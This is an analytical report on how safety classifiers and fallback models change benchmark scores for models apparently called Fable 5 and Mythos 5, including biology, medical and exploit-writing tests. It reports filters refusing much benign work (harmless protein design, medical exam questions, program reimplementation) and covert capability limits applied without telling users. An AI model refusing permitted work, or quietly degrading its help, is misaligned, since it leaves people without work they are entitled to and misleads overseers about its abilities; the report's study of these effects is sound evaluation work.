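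Block rates also depended on the type of work. Even when the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models blocked 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, which had answered all 120 exam questions, blocked 57% of the benign prompts. A biology exam may therefore trigger no blocks even when a model's filters block many laboratory design requests.

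Different developers' models block different work. GPT-5.5 blocked 97% of requests for bioinformatics scripts, counting all three risk levels, but 57% of those for structure prediction. Three of the Claude models blocked a little under half of the scripting requests and 70% to 100% of the design tasks. Scoring only the answered prompts would leave almost no scripting in GPT-5.5's test and a disproportionate amount in the Claude models' test.

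Chance had little effect on which trials Anthropic's filters blocked. Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on 703 matched trials and found only six that one version blocked and the other answered. Blocks increased with Opus 4.7 because the safeguards changed: it blocked 112 trials that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered only one that Opus 4.6 had blocked.

Block rates don't count partial answers, which were common on some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked only 17% of the dual-use prompts but left out substantial parts of the task in another 64% of its responses.

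### Hacking tasks

Anthropic has published four categories of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 and how its filter is meant to treat each one. The filter should block "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which covers penetration testing and developing exploits. It allows many "low-risk" requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It should allow benign requests, which include debugging, education and fixing known flaws.

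The available tests fit this design. Fable 5 answered all 15 of the exam questions on computer security. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, gave the model 200 tasks repairing real security flaws and found no blocks. The few refusals in PentestEval came only in the stages that produce exploits. So if a hacking benchmark mixes repair with attack, excluding the blocked tasks leaves mostly repair tasks. An evaluator who ran only ExploitBench on the public model could expect most of the test to be blocked.

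Something as simple as a web address can also trigger refusals. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) built 20 harmless practice websites with deliberate flaws and presented them under the web addresses of real organizations in fields such as healthcare and electric power. Five of the eight models refused 85% to 100% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. Some models explained that the address belonged to a real website. Adding realistic addresses to make a hacking test more lifelike may therefore cause refusals even though the tasks are no more dangerous.

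There seems to be no hacking benchmark that, like BioSecBench-Refusal, compares matched safe and dangerous tasks to distinguish blocks by current models' filters from the models' own refusals. The filters are changing quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its hacking safeguards, as Kelly reports on the blog of the software company Waxell.

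### One model, two harnesses

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same benchmark but score different tasks if they use different agent harnesses. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave agents 111 problems that involve using experimental data to work out what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. Filters blocked 17% of Claude Opus 5's runs in Claude Code and 9% in another harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. Every block on an Anthropic model came from the provider's filter. The rates probably differ because each harness adds its own instructions and presents files in its own way, so the filter receives different text.

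Excluding blocked runs can change a score substantially. On 13 problems about how easily a pathogen spreads, Opus 4.8 scored 100% in the PI harness and 58% in Claude Code when the researchers excluded blocked runs, but 38% and 36% when they counted blocks as failures. The model solved about the same share of the problems in both harnesses, but in PI the filter blocked problems that the model attempted and failed in Claude Code. This is an extreme case with only 13 problems, but the same thing happened on a smaller scale across the whole benchmark. There, Opus 4.8 scored 45% in PI and 37% in Claude Code with blocks excluded, and 31% and 26% with blocks counted as failures.

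The choice of rule also changed the ranking of the 22 combinations of model and harness. Counting blocks as failures moved Grok 4.6 in xAI's harness from fourth to first and Opus 4.8 in PI from third to eleventh. Wang and colleagues conclude that blocks distort capability scores in a way that can't be corrected, because the size and direction of the error vary between combinations.

That conclusion holds for the published totals, but with a record of which problems each harness let through, an evaluator could at least compare two runs on the problems they share, as JudgeSense did. In biology, such records are sensitive because they would also show an attacker where the filters are weak. Wang and colleagues offer their breakdown of blocks by subject and organism only to qualified partners.

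## Developers' tests of one model with and without safeguards

Developers can measure a safeguard gap directly by running the same weights on the same tasks with and without filters. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on four benchmarks. When a filter stopped Fable 5, Opus 4.8 took over, so Fable 5's results use fallback scoring.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Gap | Opus 4.8 |
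|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 | 82.7% |

The two SWE-bench sets contain real software-engineering problems, and the Pro set is harder. OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer through its graphical interface. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model carries out coding tasks from a command line.

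The filters made almost no difference on three of the four benchmarks. The half-point difference on SWE-bench Verified amounts to two or three of its 500 problems. Anthropic ran each problem five times per model, and if each model's 2,500 attempts were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores to the fallback, which is plausible, but the SWE-bench differences are too small to confirm it.

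The gap between scores with and without filters can be small even if the filters acted often. Under fallback scoring, the gap is *r*(*u* − *f*), where *r* is the share of tasks blocked and *u* − *f* is the tested model's lead over the fallback model on those tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.8 is only 1.6 points behind Mythos 5, so Fable 5 would have lost only about half a point even if the filters had sent a random 30% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. SWE-bench Pro is more informative because Opus 4.8 is 11.1 points behind. Fallback on a random 10% of its tasks would have lowered Fable 5's score by 1.1 points, so the observed gap of 0.3 points suggests that the filters rarely acted.

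All four benchmarks test coding or computer use, where one would expect a small gap. For most other benchmarks, Anthropic reported scores for only one of the two products. The biology scores, for example, are for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40% on the hardest part of BioMysteryBench, a set of problems in analyzing raw biological data that human experts had failed to solve. At launch Fable 5 passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so it would probably have scored close to 40%, but Anthropic published no figure.

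In the same results, the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on a benchmark of legal work doesn't measure the effect of safeguards, because the two were tested on different questions. Mythos 5 scored 16.9% on the public questions, and Fable 5 scored 13.3% on a separate set that the benchmark's makers keep private.

### Why Fable 5 lost more than expected on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the largest measured gap of the four and is the one for which Anthropic gives a fallback rate. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each attempted 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

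If the filters had picked trials at random, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it does on the whole benchmark, Fable 5 should have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

Fable 5 scored 84.3% with the filters, 2.6 points lower than predicted. The filters lowered its score by 3.7 points, compared with the 1.1 points expected under this simple model.

The 3.7-point gap depends on how much better Mythos 5 would have done than the fallback on the flagged trials. Dividing the gap by the fallback rate (3.7 / 0.209) puts that difference at about 18 points, whereas Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points over the whole benchmark. The filters may have flagged harder tasks, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Mythos 5 attempted the same tasks, so its score would have suffered as well if they were equally hard for both models.

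Mythos 5's lead may be larger on the kinds of task that the filters flag. For example, a lead of 18 points on the flagged fifth of the trials and 2 points on the rest would give an overall lead of 5.3 points. This explanation also fits the hacking results below, where Mythos 5 is sometimes far ahead. Anthropic didn't list the flagged tasks, so outsiders can't check whether they involved security.

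The handover itself may also lower scores, because Opus 4.8 has to continue another model's unfinished work and may misinterpret it or run out of time. Time limits matter on this benchmark, and Anthropic changed harnesses partly because the old one had 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort setting. If Mythos 5's lead on the flagged tasks were the usual 5.3 points, the handover would have to account for about another 12 points. Anthropic already has Opus 4.8's own attempts at the same tasks and could separate the two explanations by comparing them with Fable 5's flagged trials.

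Chance could account for much of the shortfall. If Fable 5 also had 445 trials and all the trials were independent, the standard error of the 2.6-point shortfall would be about 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy of at least 2.6 points a little more than one time in five. The 3.7-point gap is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8 points.

This calculation probably overstates the noise, because the trials were repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. A model that nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others will vary less from run to run than the formula implies. But running conditions add variation that the formula leaves out. The benchmark's maintainer measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%, and Anthropic got 83% with the same harness and effort setting. That two-point difference is more than half the size of the shortfall. The filters therefore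 probably lowered Fable 5's score, but the evidence is too weak to show that they lowered it by more than random fallback would have.

The scoring rule matters more than any of this. If Fable 5 solved 88% of the uninterrupted trials, it would have scored about 70% under failure scoring, and the gap would have been 18 points instead of the 3.7 under fallback scoring.

### Hacking tests without a score for Fable 5

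Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5. The model's filters fired consistently on every hacking evaluation Anthropic tried, so it concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

The most detailed evidence for this comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. It covers 41 flaws, and Anthropic ran each one five times in each of two modes. The model made a single uninterrupted attempt in one mode, while in the other the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

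If Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on these tasks, the safeguard gap is the difference in performance between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested both with safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| OSS-Fuzz: memory-writing ability or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| CyberGym: known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |
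| Firefox 147: working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

The ExploitBench figure for Mythos 5 comes from the mode in which the model is prompted to keep trying. Without those prompts, it averaged 10.44. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software without hints and then develop it toward an attack. The OSS-Fuzz row above counts the targets on which the model at least gained a way to write to memory it shouldn't control. In CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. In the Firefox test, the model is given crashes that an earlier Claude model had found and has to write an exploit that can read a secret and copy it, although the test environment lacks some of the real browser's defenses.

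The implied gap runs from under 6 percentage points to almost 80. Anthropic says the filters fired consistently on all four tests, so differences in blocking don't explain the range. The gap varies because Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by more on some kinds of work than on others, so it depends as much on Opus 4.8's ability as on the filters. The two models perform similarly at reproducing a flaw that someone has already described. On CyberGym, they both caused some kind of crash in more than 95% of tasks, which leaves little room for a difference. They differ much more at turning a crash into a working attack. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of the processor's registers, an intermediate step, but rarely got from there to running its own code.

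The same test can yield a small gap or a large one depending on what counts as success. Anthropic's September card gives Firefox results for Mythos 5 and the newer Opus 5 at two levels of success. Mythos 5 gained at least register control in 90.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 87.2%, a difference of 2.8 points. For full working exploits, the figures were 88.4% and 52.4%, a difference of 36 points. The second pair is a better measure of what a filter withholds from attackers, because an attacker needs the exploit to work.

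### How far to trust the implied gap

An implied gap is weaker evidence than a measured one because it depends on the assumption that Fable 5 followed by Opus 4.8 performs like Opus 4.8 alone. On Terminal-Bench, the predicted loss under a similar assumption was 1.1 points, but the measured loss was 3.7.

On ExploitBench, the stronger model worked for 27 turns on average before a filter stopped it. That work could raise the combined score above 5.56, and a confusing handover could lower it. Because 27 is an average, some runs may have got much further before the filter stopped them.

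The three runs that the filters missed would add only about 0.04 milestones to the average if Fable 5 did as well on them as Mythos 5 usually does. They could matter more in a risk assessment, because Mythos 5 reached full code execution on more than half of the 41 flaws, and an attacker needs only one success. For the other three tests, Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged runs with the results, so readers have to rely on its general statement that the classifiers fired consistently.

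Opus 4.8 also has its own filters. Anthropic measured the model's 5.56 milestones with all safeguards off, and it directs people who need the model for dual-use security work to a verification program. When a member of the public sends an exploit request that passes from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the request could be blocked a second time. If so, the public product would score below 5.56, and the real gap would be larger than the implied one.

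For its launch announcement, Anthropic tested the filtered model, Fable 5, on hacking tasks other than ExploitBench, using a mode that blocks flagged requests without passing them on. The classifiers kept it from making any progress. The tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, so the result applies to users who ask plainly. If the classifiers had the same effect on ExploitBench, Fable 5 would score 0 milestones there, compared with about 5.6 when blocked requests are passed on and 10.75 without filters. Only the unfiltered score measures what the model's weights can do.

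Comparisons between companies are even less certain. Anthropic lists GPT-5.5 at 4.44 milestones on ExploitBench and says it obtained the results with all safeguards off. Anthropic can switch off its own classifiers, but it doesn't explain how it would have switched off OpenAI's. If some of OpenAI's classifiers were active, GPT-5.5's score is too low, and part of Mythos 5's lead over it comes from the difference in filtering.

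Filters meant to stop hacking can also block ordinary software work. In the coding test ProgramBench, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. In June, Anthropic reported no separate Fable 5 result because the cyber classifiers block this kind of task. Mythos 5 scored 84–93%, depending on how many attempts it had, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. Outside testers ran into the same filter, and a chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench.

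### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one set of weights. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer version.) The summary table lists the two products in a single column, mostly with one score for both. The clearest exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of 66 tasks that emphasizes science and advanced engineering.

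| Model | Score | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is 5.1 points. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the gap is about two standard errors from zero. The June result is in the same direction, and together the two results make it unlikely that chance explains the whole difference.

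The filters removed more than half of Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5, the next model down. Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 8.6 points, but Fable 5.1 leads it by only 3.5. If the filters switched to Opus 5 at random, they would have to do so in about 59% of trials to produce this gap. The actual rate could be much lower if they mostly flagged tasks on which Mythos 5.1 has a large lead. At a fallback rate of 20%, for instance, Mythos 5.1 would need a lead of about 25 points on the flagged trials. Anthropic gives no rate for this benchmark, but it says the tasks include computational biology and work on graphics chip performance. Both are close to subjects that the filters cover.

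The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request, which makes the calculation harder. When Anthropic tested the behavior of the full public system, hacking requests went to Opus 4.8 and requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5. An evaluator would need to know Opus 4.8's benchmark score and how many trials went to each model.

The summary table is not a reliable basis for computing the same gap for the older pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It shows "42% (45%)" for them, and the 45% may be either Mythos 5's score or Fable 5's result on the public leaderboard, which was 44.5%. If it is the leaderboard result, the 3-point gap would be the difference between two runs of the same filtered product.

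For hacking, Anthropic again reported results only for the unfiltered model and treated the public one as equal to Opus 4.8, which is still the fallback. Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 milestones on ExploitBench when prompted to keep trying, up from Mythos 5's 10.75. The implied gap between the unfiltered and public models therefore grew from about 5.2 milestones to 7.1. It grew because the model behind the filter is more capable, and would have done so even if Anthropic had not changed the classifiers.

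The assumption behind that gap may also be weaker than it was in June. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. OSS-Fuzz gives partial credit for finding a flaw that crashes an open-source program, a step that comes before any attack, so Fable 5.1 might earn some of that credit itself before a classifier stopped it. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.7% on that measure and Opus 4.8 scored 61.5% in June, so treating Fable 5.1 as Opus 4.8 could understate the public model's score by as much as 17 points. Anthropic reports that the classifiers still fired consistently on all of its hacking tests, but not how early in each run.

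Anthropic also reported ProgramBench results again in September, this time with scores for the public models. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% and Fable 5 scored 86.3%. Anthropic had left Fable 5 out in June because of the filters, and it doesn't explain how it obtained the new score or how often another model answered. If Opus 4.8 produced most of the answers, the 86.3% mostly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. The figure also isn't comparable with the June results, because Anthropic changed which hidden tests count.

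Anthropic was more explicit about its setup for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against expert-written criteria. It ran Fable 5.1 with the classifiers active and Opus 5 as the fallback. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% and Opus 5 67.1%. Because the two models score about the same, even frequent blocks would probably barely change Fable 5.1's score, so the result is weak evidence of how often doctors or patients would encounter the filters.

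Anthropic has compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 more directly on behavior than on hacking skill. It ran about 720 simulated investigations on each to look for conduct such as helping a user do harm. Fable 5.1 had all its filters and fallbacks. Mythos 5.1 had every filter except the one for hacking, and when a filter blocked it, it stopped instead of passing the task to another model. Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse on several measures because it fell back to older models, which behave less well. The comparison shows that a developer can test the whole public system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, since Mythos 5.1 kept most of them.

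### OpenAI's earlier paired scores

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called for a risk rating both before and after safety measures. OpenAI therefore labeled test results "pre-mitigation" or "post-mitigation" in the system cards for its o1 and o3-mini models, published in 2024 and early 2025.

These pairs are harder to interpret than Anthropic's because the post-mitigation models had received additional safety training, which changed their weights. A difference between the two versions' scores could therefore come from refusals or from a change in ability. The post-mitigation models generally refused long written questions about creating biological threats, so a low score on these was evidence that the safety training worked but revealed little about the model's knowledge. In its revised framework of April 2025,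 OpenAI moved away from paired ratings and asked for separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards.

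## What outside evaluators found with the filters on

Most outside testers could use Fable 5 only with its filters on, so they could not repeat Anthropic's paired comparison, and each had to decide how to score blocked requests. That decision changed science scores a great deal but had very little effect on scores for most office work.

### Two scores on one science exam

When Vals AI, a company that ranks models on professional and academic tests, evaluated Fable 5, the model refused so many biology and hacking questions that Vals let Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 would not. Vals lists four benchmarks that this mainly affected, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this lowered Fable 5's GPQA score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd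 to 94th.

If Vals computed both scores from the same runs, the filters blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the exam. The two scoring rules differ only in how they treat blocked questions, so the 37.6-point difference comes entirely from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right. That makes 37.6% the minimum. The maximum is 44.4% because Fable 5 itself answered the other 55.6% of the questions correctly. Leaving out the blocked questions would have given Fable 5 a score between 89% and 100%.

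*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic measured the unfiltered model at about 94% on GPQA. Fallback scoring came within a point of that result, while failure scoring was 38 points too low. But GPQA is an easy case for fallback scoring. Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 85% of the blocked questions correctly, so using its answers lowered the score only slightly.

The 94% and the 93.18% also come from different testers using different settings, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the filters. Testers can get different scores even for the same product. Vals and Anthropic both ran Fable 5 with the fallback on in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line coding test, and Vals measured it at 80.5% while Anthropic measured it at 84.3%. That difference is about as large as the 3.7 points Anthropic found between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

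### Why the overall index barely moved

Vals combines several of its benchmarks into an overall index. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA score by 37.6 points but its index score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The index fell too little for averaging alone to explain. If GPQA had been one of ten equally weighted tests, its loss would have lowered the index by 3.8 points. The index fell by only 0.22, so GPQA's weight was at most 0.6%, and it was almost certainly not included at all. The index fell so little because it mostly measured work that the filters didn't affect. A biologist using it to choose a model couldn't have known from it that the filters blocked two fifths of a science exam.

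Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before launch and published only blended scores, in which Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Fable 5 came first on the company's index of ten benchmarks, with 64.9. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On a set of realistic office tasks, it took over only 2% of the time.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, Fable 5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 scored about 46%. Safety filters flagged 9% of the questions, and Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on those. If Opus 4.8 did as well on them as on the whole exam, counting them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score to about 49% and cut its lead from about seven points to three.

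Fable 5's filters do not cover pure mathematics, so the scoring rule should matter least there. The research group Epoch AI tested Fable 5 on its FrontierMath problems, using its standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the lower three tiers and 88% in the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

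A leaderboard position can also come almost entirely from the fallback model's work. Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks on ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding a program from its compiled version, and still took first place, according to *交白卷也排第一？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The fallback rate was 100%, so Opus 4.8 probably did the tasks and earned the ranking listed under Fable 5's name.

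The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, did not publish a verified score for Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic required every user to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation declined to expose its private questions on those terms.

### When another model finishes the job

Long tasks are harder to score because the filters can intervene halfway through. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains about 1,500 tasks in 55 professional fields, many taken from projects that experts had completed at work. The agent gets a virtual machine with the software a professional would use, and a program checks the finished file against a reference or a list of criteria.

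The testers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and that the filters labeled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6% | not given |
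| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

*Pass rates on Agents' Last Exam, from Claude's Benchmark Problems.*

The filters sorted the tasks by subject, so the diverted ones contain more science and may be harder or easier than the rest. Fable 5 might have scored differently on the two groups even without filters. The 5.2-point difference between its first two rows therefore does not isolate the filters' effect.

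GPT-5.5's results are weak evidence that the handover lowered Fable 5's score. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% of all tasks. If both figures cover the same tasks as Fable 5's, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted tasks, so those were no harder for it than the others. But GPT-5.5 has different strengths and ran in a different harness. As on Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8's own attempts at the diverted tasks would be a better check.

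The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the filters had diverted 35% of the tasks, Fable 5's combined pass rate would be 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15%. Perhaps the testers counted some refusals that never led to a handover, or weighted the tasks unevenly. Calculating a safeguard gap from these numbers would be unwise.

### Medical exams

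The most careful outside study of Fable 5 is probably *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, by Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026). They tested the model through the API on eight medical and biological benchmarks, graded the answers against fixed keys, and recorded refusals separately. No fallback model answered any of the 1,945 refused questions.

| Benchmark | Blocked | Blocks counted as wrong | Blocks left out | Best of three other models |
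|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

*Scores for Fable 5, from Okonkwo and colleagues. The other models are GPT-5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, which refused almost nothing on these tests.*

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every benchmark once refused questions are left out. The strength of the evidence varies a lot between the three exams. On MedXpertQA, Fable 5 leads even if every refused question counts as wrong, so its lead there doesn't depend on how refusals are scored.

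The study doesn't establish Fable 5's lead on PubMedQA, because it compares accuracy on the 800 questions Fable 5 answered with the other models' accuracy on all 1,000. Opus 4.6 got 766 right in total, so its accuracy on those 800 could be anywhere from 71% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 200 it got right. Scoring all four models on the same 800 questions would show whether Fable 5 leads on them.

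The study's MedQA results can be used to estimate how much the filters lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 222 by refusing and 36 by answering wrongly. The other three models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly. Even if all 36 wrong answers were among the 215, every other model got at least 179 of the refused questions right. Fable 5 could probably have answered most of those too. If it could have answered all 179, its unfiltered score would be at least 93.8%. The score can't be higher than 97.2% because of the 36 wrong answers. Exclusion scoring gave 96.6%, which is probably close to the unfiltered score.

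The refused questions were not a random sample. On MedQA, 92% of them came from the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. Leaving them out shifted the test toward clinical practice. The score changed little because both kinds of question were easy for the model.

On RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, the filters blocked 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The study gives Fable 5's accuracy for its top-ranked diagnosis as 0.36%. This matches four correct answers out of all 1,122 cases, which means blocked cases were counted as failures. The study describes the figure as based on the six usable answers, but one correct answer out of six would already be 17%. Leaving out the blocked cases would give four out of six, or 67%. Neither 0.36% nor 67% is a useful measure of diagnostic skill.

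Some of the blocks came after Fable 5 had started to answer. For 39 of the 305 refused questions on the text version of MedXpertQA, the response included substantial clinical reasoning. An evaluator could read these partial responses for evidence of what the model knew, although none of them counts as an answer.

### The filters changed after launch

A score for Fable 5 also needs a date, because Anthropic changed the safeguards several times in the first three months. The first change was to the limits on the model's help with building frontier AI models. At launch, Anthropic applied these limits without telling the user. According to 机器之心, it did so by altering prompts and adjusting the model's internal activity. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10 that the company had reversed this policy after researchers accused it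 of "secret sabotage". From then on, flagged requests went visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API gave a reason for each refusal.

These hidden limits are worse for an evaluator than a block, because no scoring rule can correct for them. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted by thezvi), but they would have affected a far larger share of any benchmark on AI research.

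The July change shows most clearly what one additional filter can do. Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks from professional work, tested Fable 5 in June and again after it returned with the new hacking classifier, and reported the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
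| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the drop on APEX-SWE, a software-engineering test, came from observability tasks, where the model diagnoses faults from the logs and measurements of a running system. Scores on APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, stayed level. This pattern suggests that the new filter caused the drop, because a weaker model would probably have scored lower on the professional tasks too.

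The size of the drop is surprising, though, because Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it scores about the same on observability tasks, it trails the June version of Fable 5 on them by about 24 points. A loss of 19 points would then mean either that the filter diverted roughly four fifths of those tasks, or that it diverted fewer and the handovers themselves also lowered the score. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks the filter diverted, so it isn't possible to tell which.

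In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It also made the newer Opus 5 the fallback for blocked biology requests, which can by itself raise scores that include the fallback model's answers. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June and 55.5% in the results Artificial Analysis published in September. Fewer blocks, a stronger fallback model or a change in the test could each explain the increase.

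### Fable 5.1

The filters on Fable 5.1 let more security work through. In *Agents on Rails*, a test using the web framework Ruby on Rails, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) remarked that the model "does security work now". It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs.

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well a language model can simulate an environment in text, and it reports results for both versions. The filters flagged nearly all the blocked items as hacking, and no fallback model handled them.

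| Model | Items blocked | Blocks counted as wrong | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.6% | 36.6% |
| Opus 5 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 44.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.3% | 44.9% |

*The third column follows from the other two, which come from GlobeBench.*

Fable 5.1 appears to be three times as good as Fable 5 under failure scoring, but no better under exclusion scoring. The large increase mostly reflects the looser filter, since 5.1 answered about three times as many items. The exclusion result may also be misleading, because Fable 5 answered only 323 of about 1,630 items. If those were easier than the ones 5.1 answered, exclusion scoring would hide real progress. Comparing the two versions on the items both answered would be fairer.

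Vals again ran the new model with fallbacks, this time using both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to work out all three scores on two benchmarks. A fallback model helped with 23 of 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 195 of 262 on SRE Bench.

| Scoring rule | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Failure | 79.0% | 10.7% |
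| Exclusion | 86.5% | 41.8% |

*The exclusion scores are calculated from the counts that Vals AI published.*

On SRE Bench, the highest score is nearly four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%, while the runs that involved a fallback model passed 32 of 195, or 16%. Fable 5.1 may be much better than the older models, or the filters may have left it the easier tasks. The blended score of 22.9% mostly measures how well the other two models finish tasks that Fable 5.1 started.

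Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered the Vals index score by 1.02 points for Fable 5.1 and by 0.22 points for Fable 5, even though Fable 5.1 has looser filters. The two drops may come from different sets of tests, because the index seems to have changed. Vals listed Fable 5 at 75.15% in June and now lists it at 66.54%.

Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 66, again with fallback, and reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This can't be compared with the 8% of tasks it reported in June. A science question blocked at the start uses far fewer tokens than a long coding job, so the fallback models could handle a high share of tasks while producing a low share of tokens.

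In biology, the new version remained hard to test. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,500 times across its benchmarks, and the model refused all the long tasks. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100. With 93 unanswered, its true score could lie anywhere in a 93-point range. LatchBio abandoned a numerical comparison with Opus 5 and described individual tasks instead. In one, for example, Fable 5.1 identified that its samples came from the same people at different times, while Opus 5 treated them as independent.

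Refusal rates depended heavily on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code on everything outside biosecurity, so an evaluator can't work out a harness correction for one model and apply it to the next.

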